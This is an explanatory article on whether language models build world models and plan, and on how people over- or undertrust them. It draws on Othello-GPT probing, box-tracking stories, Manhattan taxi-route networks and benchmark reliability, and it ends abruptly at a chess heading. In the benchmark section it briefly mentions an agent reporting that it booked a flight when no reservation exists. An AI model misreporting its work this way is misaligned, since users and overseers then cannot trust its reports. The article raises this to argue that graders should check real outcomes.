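# World models and planning in large language models, and how far people overtrust them

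## What the models are, and four questions to keep apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask them medical and legal questions, use them to make forecasts and plans, and often act on the results. In early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

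How wise it is to act on a model's output depends on four things. The first is how well the model represents the situation internally (researchers call such a representation a world model). The second is how well it plans, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state of affairs to a goal. The other two are how accurately users and organisations judge the model's reliability, and what they do when it is wrong.

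### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units in layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the network computes. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the training with the sentence about the quick brown fox. The network receives "The quick brown fox" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in this example. The sentence continues with "jumps", so the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make "jumps" more probable. Then the network receives "The quick brown fox jumps", and the target is "over". Writing xₜ for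 the token at position t, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is large when the network gave the real next tokens low probabilities. If "jumps" had a probability of 0.2, it adds about 1.6 to the total; at 0.8 it adds about 0.2. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

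*Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the software generates text by adding one predicted token to the text so far and running the network again on the longer text. The software usually chooses among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text and may not answer a question put to it. Suppose a traveller comes home from a long flight with one sore, swollen calf and asks whether it needs a doctor. It does, promptly, because a blood clot can cause exactly this. A base model might continue with another person's complaint about their own leg, a stranger's guess, or a page from a health leaflet, since all of these follow such questions on the internet. Predicting medical writing well takes a good deal of medical information, but the model is trained to predict likely text, and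 the formula above does not distinguish a true continuation from a common one.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Part of it is more next-token prediction, now on chosen examples such as questions with good replies. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the weights shift towards the rewarded kind. Sometimes the reward comes from people's ratings. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches or the program runs. This difference matters for the traveller because a question about one particular calf has no automatic check as clear-cut as the one for a sum, and a rater can prefer a reply because it reads well.

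### Reasoning models, agents and harnesses

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning wrongly answered "sugar cube" and then gave a tidy, line-by-line explanation of how a sugar cube fitted. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power each time someone uses the model, and they can also go off track or become repetitive.

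An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions and seeing their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming. Software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the software has to condense the text when it grows too long.

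The software around the model is the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures: one builds the text that the model receives, one carries out the model's actions and records what happened, and one determines when to stop. An agent is a pair, a model m and a harness h, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats plain question answering as the limiting case, in which the agent calls the model once and takes no action.

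So the traveller could be using quite different systems under one brand name. A bare chat window gives the model only what the traveller typed. Another harness might give the same model the traveller's medical record and a search tool for clinical guidelines.

### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and the score is usually the share of tasks the system passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, points out that an agent's grader should check the actual outcome as well as what the agent says. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

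A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. On *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 66.5 to 73.1 depending on which of seven harnesses ran it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists other things that can affect a score, including the wording of the instructions, the company whose servers run the model, and technical problems. OpenAI, for example, ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in one coding benchmark when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Chance also affects scores. GPQA-Diamond, a well-known science test, has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and small leads mean very little.

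A score also needs a date, because an old one can understate what current models can do. Anthropic notes that language models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. An old benchmark can also overstate the ability of newer models, because its questions may have circulated and ended up in their training text.

Even a current score can be used to estimate two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026), from the US government's standards institute, separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark holds only a sample of those questions. Neither is enough for the traveller, because a medical exam question normally contains the facts that decide the answer, while a worried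 person at a keyboard may not think to mention the flight.

### Capability, reliability, trust and reliance

People often mix up four questions when they argue about whether a model is "good enough". What can the system do at its best? How reliable is it on this kind of case? How reliable do people think it is? And what do people do with its output? Almost any combination of answers is possible.

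Capability is what a model can do in the best case. An example is whether a model can work out that one swollen calf after a long flight may mean a blood clot, when it has the full story, time to reason and a decent harness. A few clear successes are enough to show that it can.

Reliability is how often the system is right on the kind of case in hand, including on repeated tries and small variations. For the traveller, the question is whether the answer is still right if the message says "leg" instead of "calf", leaves out the flight, or is sent again an hour later. Anthropic's guide uses a simple calculation to show how far reliability can differ from what the system is able to do. Suppose a system succeeds on 75% of tries. The chance that at least one of three tries succeeds, which indicates what is possible, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, which matters more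 to someone who has to depend on every answer, is 0.75³, or about 42%.

That arithmetic assumes that each try is an independent draw with the same odds. A system could also reach 75% by always getting the same three-quarters of the cases right and the rest wrong. Then both figures would be 75%, and asking again would not help a traveller whose case the system gets wrong.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four questions: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its expressed confidence indicates when it will fail, and how bad its failures are. They measure these separately from accuracy, so an agent that fails at the same task every time counts as perfectly consistent. Someone deciding whether to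 have a leg checked for a clot also needs the answer to be accurate. Severity matters here too, because an accuracy score counts sending a healthy person to a clinic and keeping a person with a clot at home as one error each, although the second is much more dangerous.

Rabanser and colleagues also observe that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. Suppose a checklist program has a single rule, that anyone with one swollen calf after a long flight should see a doctor that day. It cannot discuss a rash or a headache, but on the one case it covers, it may well be more dependable than a model that can discuss anything.

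Trust is a person's belief about how reliable a system is, and overtrust is believing a system to be more reliable than it is. In 2004 Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed decades of work on autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery. It describes trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about the system. Trust can be specific, where a person judges each function separately, or diffuse, where a person extends one overall impression to everything the system does. Diffuse trust seems an obvious hazard with a chatbot. If it has helped the traveller with a recipe and a letter to the landlord, that is almost no evidence that it is reliable about blood clots.

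Reliance is acting on what the system says, as when the traveller follows its advice to stay on the sofa or go to the clinic. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the other factors that affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. A traveller far from any clinic, late on a Sunday, might be in that position. Someone can also fully believe the advice to see a doctor but skip the visit because of the bill.

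Overreliance is usually defined as accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance as rejecting it when it is right. Neither measures trust directly. Suppose a model's advice about symptoms is right 95 times in 100, and a traveller knows this. Following the advice the other five times is overreliance, even though the traveller's belief about the model is accurate. Conversely, someone who thinks the model never errs overtrusts it, but does not overrely on it when the answer happens to be correct. Agreement with the model is even weaker evidence of trust, since a traveller who had already decided to go to the clinic before reading the reply did not rely on it.

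Overtrust is a gap between belief and fact, so it can appear at any level of capability. The model that is right 95 times in 100 is very good, but a user who thinks it practically never errs overtrusts it. If the checklist program is right in 80 of every 100 cases it covers, a user who thinks it is no better than a coin toss undertrusts it, even though the program is weak. Lee and See give real cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

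A better system can leave its users worse off if their trust rises faster than its reliability. In an invented example, a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100. Its users know this, so they check every answer and catch 90% of the errors, missing two. A successor gives only five wrong answers in 100, but its users are so impressed that they stop checking and miss all five. A benchmark would show only the improvement in accuracy from 80% to 95%.

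## What it means for a language model to have a world model

Researchers look for world models inside neural networks because a correct answer does not show how a network arrived at it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but it had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer because the photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. The same problem could affect a traveller who asks a chatbot about a swollen calf. A chatbot that relies on stock phrases about flights and legs may fail when someone describes the symptom in an unusual way, whereas one that represents the clot and its causes is more likely to cope.

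Researchers disagree about what such a representation has to do before it deserves the name "world model".

### Tables, maps, orreries and simulators

Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions, ranks lowest. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun, but not where the Earth will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that calculates gravity.

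The published definitions fall at different points on this scale. Mitchell, whose definition is near the top, describes world models as compressed models that capture causes and that a person or machine can run forward to get predictions. Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, requires "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of things. His example is an ant that keeps a running record of its position as it wanders, and can therefore walk straight home. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a system that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Under behavioural definitions, a system has a world model if its outputs fit the world, regardless of how it works inside.

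### A definition that looks inside the network

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a deliberately undemanding definition. A network must represent the current state of the world, but it does not have to work out what an action would change. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a neural network.

The world, W, is the real living room. A camera takes images of the room. This step is the observation function, α, and the images are the network's input, X. The network's output, Y, is a set of motor commands. We can divide the network in two at some layer. The first stage, f₁, turns each image into a pattern of internal activity, Z, and the second stage, f₂, turns that activity into motor commands.

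The world model, M, is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. There are two ways to fill it in. A person can look at the room and mark where the robot is, which is the modelling function φ₁. Or a simple function g can calculate the position from the network's internal activity. The network contains a world model if the two agree for every state w of the room:

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Suppose the robot is two metres from one wall and one metre from another, so the person writes down (2, 1). The camera takes a picture, and the first stage turns it into a few hundred numbers. If g turns those numbers into (2, 1), the equation holds for this position, though real networks satisfy it only approximately. In practice g is a probe, which researchers train to recover some fact from a network's activity.

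Both φ₁ and g have to be simple. Otherwise g could work out the robot's location by itself, even from activity that was little more than a copy of the picture. Researchers often allow only linear functions, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Even a simple probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover it from the input. If sensors in the room sent the robot its coordinates, finding those coordinates inside the network would not show that the network had learned them. This condition matters for language models because counts of which words appear near each other already contain, in roughly linear form, facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Linear probes have recovered geography from language models' activity,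 but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work is needed to show that the models learned this map. The same caution applies to measurements over time, because by a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough series of single readings from a moving system can be enough to reconstruct its full state.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either. If the robot's task were to report its position, we would expect its internal state to encode that position, so the encoding would not be emergent.

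A world model is "causal" if the network uses it to compute its output. A network controlling a robot could hold the robot's position in some of its units and calculate the motor commands entirely from others. To check for this, researchers change the internal activity and observe the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that unit at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive. The unit affected the tone, although it could not determine the next character by itself.

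Finally, a world model can be "local", meaning it works only in some situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

### Two hard cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a tic-tac-toe program that stores every possible sequence of moves and the resulting board. Its predictions are perfect, so it passes any behavioural test that only checks predictions. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, because it only looks up entries in a list. The program does output the board, but that is its task, so the board fails the test for emergence.

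The reinforcement-learning definition also has trouble excluding the table. If one more move is added to the sequence, the table supplies the next board, which is what that definition requires. The robot vacuum represents its position and uses it, but nothing in the example calculates where the robot would be after a left turn. It therefore has a world model by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg but not by the standard of reinforcement learning. By Marcus's standard, it has one only if it remembers its position. If the network works out the position afresh from every image and keeps nothing, it has no persistent representation, whereas the ant does.

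A big practical advantage of behavioural definitions is that outsiders can apply them to a commercial model whose internal activity they cannot inspect. These definitions can also be demanding if the tests go beyond the next step. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) mentions networks that predicted city routes almost perfectly from incoherent maps, and others that predicted planetary orbits without recovering Newton's mechanics.

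To show that a network simulates the future, researchers need evidence that it represents future states as well as the present one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found such evidence in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine rather than a language model. Leela's internal activity represented good future moves, and in certain positions its choice of move depended on these representations. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets out a stricter test for networks that generate a sequence of states. A single change to the internal activity should produce the intended sequence of later states without further intervention, while a random change or one aimed at the wrong target should not.

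### The Othello experiments

Much of the debate about language models goes back to *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, not on sentences. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves therefore does not directly give the colours on the board, and one has to work them out.

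Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network's task was to continue a list of moves with a legal one. It received no rules or information about the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

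Kenneth Li (2023), in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, uses an imagined crow to explain the rest of the experiment. The crow sits outside a window, where it can't see the board, and hears two players call out their moves. After a while it starts to call out legal moves itself. Then the players find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. One of them rearranges the seed, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

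In the analogy, probing the network corresponds to finding the seed. For each square, a probe predicted from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer of units, were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

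Li, Hopkins and colleagues intervened on the network in a way that corresponds to rearranging the seed. They altered its activity until the probe indicated that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish its calculation. They compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. They repeated this on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network was using its internal representation of the board.

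In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell describes being unimpressed at first because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to do much of the computation itself. If the model's internal activity were only a compressed list of the moves so far, the probe could learn to calculate the board state from that list.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed that objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it was, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%. The old labels had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear function cannot make that switch. The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change a disc's colour, they only had to add the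 direction for "mine" to the network's activity, and these interventions averaged 0.10 errors. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

Othello-GPT therefore largely meets the conditions of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A simple function recovers the board from the trained network and does far worse on an untrained one. The network outputs a move, not a board, and changing the represented board changes the move. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could recover the whole board. Interventions on the board still worked in these positions, so the network probably has more than one way of finding a legal move.

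In mid-2024, a group of student researchers examined how Othello-GPT calculates the state of the board. According to Mitchell, they found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just taken square A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule and others are sometimes wrong, but together the rules nearly always produce the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' movements fairly well using many special-purpose parts, and points out that such rules would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board.

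This reading is compatible with the probe results, because the network's activity represents the board in either case. The dispute is about whether a representation built from such rules is abstract enough to count as a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that many networks may combine a world model with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of what the network does.

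In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the exercise with four older language models (GPT-2, Bart, T5 and Flan-T5) and three newer ones (Qwen2.5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral). They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' activity to the board without labelled examples, and that the models had learned very similar features of the board. The result therefore does not depend on the design of one small network. But they trained these models on Othello moves, so their result does not show that an ordinary chatbot keeps track of the board when a user types in a game.

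### Do full-sized models keep track of a situation?

For models trained on ordinary text, some of the best evidence comes from simple stories about where things are. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts about seven boxes. The opening sentence lists what each box contains, and instructions follow, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

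Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the activity at that last word. One kind had to identify which box each object was in, and the other only whether each object was in the box being asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. The probes for the one relevant box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Tang and colleagues also studied the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that the models collect the relevant facts once it becomes clear which ones are needed, rather than updating a picture of the whole situation as the text goes along.

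A weakness of this method is that when an object is removed from a box in the text, the model attaches a kind of tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, not just for that box. The model could then wrongly leave the object out of a later answer about another box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of mistake, confirmed that the models made them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

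Yet models can answer such questions very well. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short, natural-sounding stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and gave them to 48 people and to language models. People's accuracy at recalling an object's final location fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complicated ones they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed close to 100% throughout. Their accuracy also stayed high when the objects had made-up names, so the models were not just guessing based on where objects usually go.

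The two findings are compatible because a language model can draw on the whole text while it answers, so it can be right without keeping a running record. Judged by their behaviour, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B track the situation in these stories better than people do, although some of the much smaller models that Drożdż and Heilbron tested did worse. The boxes experiment suggests that even models that answer this well may lack the continually updated representation that Marcus asks for. In CodeLlama, Tang and colleagues found something closer to a local world model, limited to the one box in question.

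Probe results on stories need careful reading. Drożdż and Heilbron note that an influential 2021 result got most of its accuracy from trivial cases. How much text a probe can combine also matters. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the state of a story after every sentence, and it distinguishes between what a decoder can recover from a single internal state and what it pieces together from several sentences.

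The models in these studies are older and much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The second limit may be important because a reasoning model could list the contents of every box after each instruction. Its text would then contain a running record, whether or not its internal activity did.

### From a readable board to understanding

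Ng (2023), in *Does AI Understand the World?*, calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models, and argues that to some extent they understand the world. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A simple probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity.
2. So the network represents the board.
3. The network uses this representation to choose its moves.
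4. A network that represents the state of a game and uses it has a world model of the game.
5. A system with a world model of a game understands the game, at least in part.
6. Language models trained on human text resemble Othello-GPT in this respect.

Nobody disputes that the probes work, but a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. The interventions provide that evidence, with some reservations about the end of the game. Whether the result counts as a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it one. Mitchell accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but finds no proof that it is abstract or easy to use for other questions.

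Extending the Othello finding to models trained on human text is more controversial. Ng has "little doubt" that it extends, partly because a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which seems hard to explain without some understanding. Ng also grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, and so considers the question philosophical.

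Mitchell thinks the evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still weak. People have small working memories and think slowly, so they have to form compact models that apply widely. A network with billions of weights can store an enormous number of narrow rules, so it has less need for such models. If Mitchell is right, language models should do worse in sufficiently new situations, such as the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

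Marcus rejects the leap altogether, though he accepts Othello as the one solid result of its kind. One of his reasons is that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates it. Another is that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a chess game. In games that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from attack, which is illegal.

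These mistakes show that some models of mid-2025 could not track a chessboard reliably. The models may still have had a partial representation of the board made of heuristics, since that would also fail some of the time. The mistakes do not settle what the models of late 2026 can do. The difficulty of pointing to a stored fact may be due as much to the limits of the tools as to the contents of the network. The boxes experiment supports Marcus better, because it tested for a running record of the whole situation and found none.

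Whether having a world model amounts to understanding is a separate question. Kenneth Li makes no claim about whether the crow understands the game, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would rather drop the word "understanding". Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a world model is not enough for understanding, though they do not deny that AI models may understand things.

Their main example is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641 by lining up 641 dominoes and tips the first. A particular row falls if the machine finds a divisor, and for 641 it stays up. Someone using a world model that tracked every domino could explain this only by saying that the neighbouring dominoes had not fallen either, and so on back through the machine. They would miss the real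 explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. A person can check every line of a proof without seeing why the lines come in that order. Someone can also picture Niels Bohr's atom, with electrons jumping between fixed orbits, without knowing why Bohr proposed it. He wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

A world model could arguably include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi argue that if states can be anything, any failure can be patched by adding another state, and the idea of a world model no longer explains much. Their argument is less convincing against Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who limit what counts. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, then test whether a simple probe recovers primality from its activity and whether changing that part of the activity changes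 its predictions. Either test could fail, but success would not help with Bohr, because the reason for proposing a theory is not part of the state of any atom.

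## Accurate predictions without a coherent world model

A simple check for a world model is to give a network the start of a game or journey and see whether the next step it predicts is legal. Othello-GPT passed this check almost perfectly, but a network can pass it without representing anything about the current position. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Harvard and MIT proposed harder tests, and networks with nearly flawless predictions failed them. Replies published in 2026 dispute what some of those failures mean.

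### A player that ignores the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to explain the problem. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. The game continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only when its column is full. To find the legal moves, a player only needs to know how many discs are in each column.

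On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would name a legal move in more than 99% of all states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, which gives 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, or about 99.3%, no column is full, so every move is legal.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the rules if it separates legal from illegal next steps without error after every possible sequence. The random program shows that a system can make almost no errors without coming close to recovering the rules.

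### The compression and distinction tests

The harder tests apply to any world that is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state each action leads to. Othello and a street map both qualify. A theorem of Myhill and Nerode from the 1950s shows that any two different states of such a world (in its simplest description) differ in which sequences of actions can legally follow, but the difference may take several steps to appear. Suppose a game is played by dropping discs into columns that hold 1,000 each, and the first column has 998 discs on one board and 999 on another, while the other columns are nearly empty. Any single move is legal on both boards, but two moves in the first column are legal only on the board with 998.

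The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. For the traveller with the swollen calf, compression would mean getting the same advice when a message gives the same facts in a different order, and distinction would mean getting different advice when the facts differ in a way that matters.

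To state this formally, let L_W(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q. Let L_m(s) be the set that model m accepts after sequence s, where "accepts" means that every step gets a probability above some threshold (1% in the main experiments). The boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the shortest continuations that tell the two states apart. They are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and up to their last step they are legal from both. B_m(s₁, s₂) is the corresponding boundary for what the model accepts. Writing A \ B for the members of A that are not in B,

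recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

The distinction test reports recall, the share of the real differences between two states that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real. In the compression test, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so there are no real differences. The model scores 1 if it produces no differences between the two sequences and 0 if it produces any.

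The random Connect-4 program accepts every move after every sequence, so it scores perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall. A tester therefore needs both measures.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi trips in Manhattan and wrote each trip as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions through a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to predict the next direction without giving them a map. The networks had 89 million or 1.5 billion weights.

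Each network was trained on one of three sets of rides: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random routes. Given new pairs of intersections, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

| Training rides | Next turn legal | Probe finds the taxi | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
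|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | ~100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | ~100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | ~100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The three networks scored about the same on the older tests, shown in the second and third columns. The random-walk network did much better than the others on the new tests, but it still failed the compression test half the time.

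Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program put the intersections in their true places and invented a street only when no real street could explain the route. From 6,400 routes by the random-walk network, it drew a tangled map, with some streets labelled north-west but running east and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors could not explain the tangled map.

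The lack of a coherent world model might matter to a driver who has to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes when they replaced half of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three-quarters.

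Othello networks showed a similar contrast. A network trained on random games, like the one in the probing experiments, scored 98% on compression and almost perfectly on distinction. A network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and when a tenth of its moves were replaced, it completed only 5% of games legally. Random games and rides probably help because they include awkward situations that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid.

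### A good map and a lost taxi

A network could produce a route with nonexistent streets because its internal map is bad, or because it fails to track the taxi's location on a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal representations of the random-walk network and found a good map. They could read off the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given a location and a turn, a probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

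The network also used this map. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of scenes, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from that intersection, compared with none before the edit. A separate part of its activity encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed that part, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

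They trace the illegal turns to the way the network stores locations. It represents some 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long trips. In the map-drawing test, the shortest route to the typical destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. More than half of the illegal moves came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such cases make up only 0.1% of the training data.

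The compression score also depends heavily on trip length. The test samples 30 continuations, and a single improbable step in any of them fails the pair, so longer trips have more chances to fail. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes to an intersection fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 98% for the nearest destinations to 17% for the farthest. Yet the network's activity indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. Artificially strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position throughout each ride raised the network's overall compression score from 52% to 69%.

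This is strong evidence against the original diagnosis of the random-walk network, but the two networks trained on shortest routes probably do lack a coherent map. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from them, and these networks almost never completed the hardest detour test. The earlier probe had located the taxi in over 90% of cases, but it used a different method and counted positions along rides, not intersections.

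Whether a taxi gets lost despite a good map or because of a bad one makes little difference to a passenger. It matters more to a developer, because training on trips to more distant destinations may fix the first problem. The training task can matter too. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports the best map scores for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state, a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on shortest routes had better compression and detour scores when they were trained to predict several steps at once.

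### Chess against a hostile opponent

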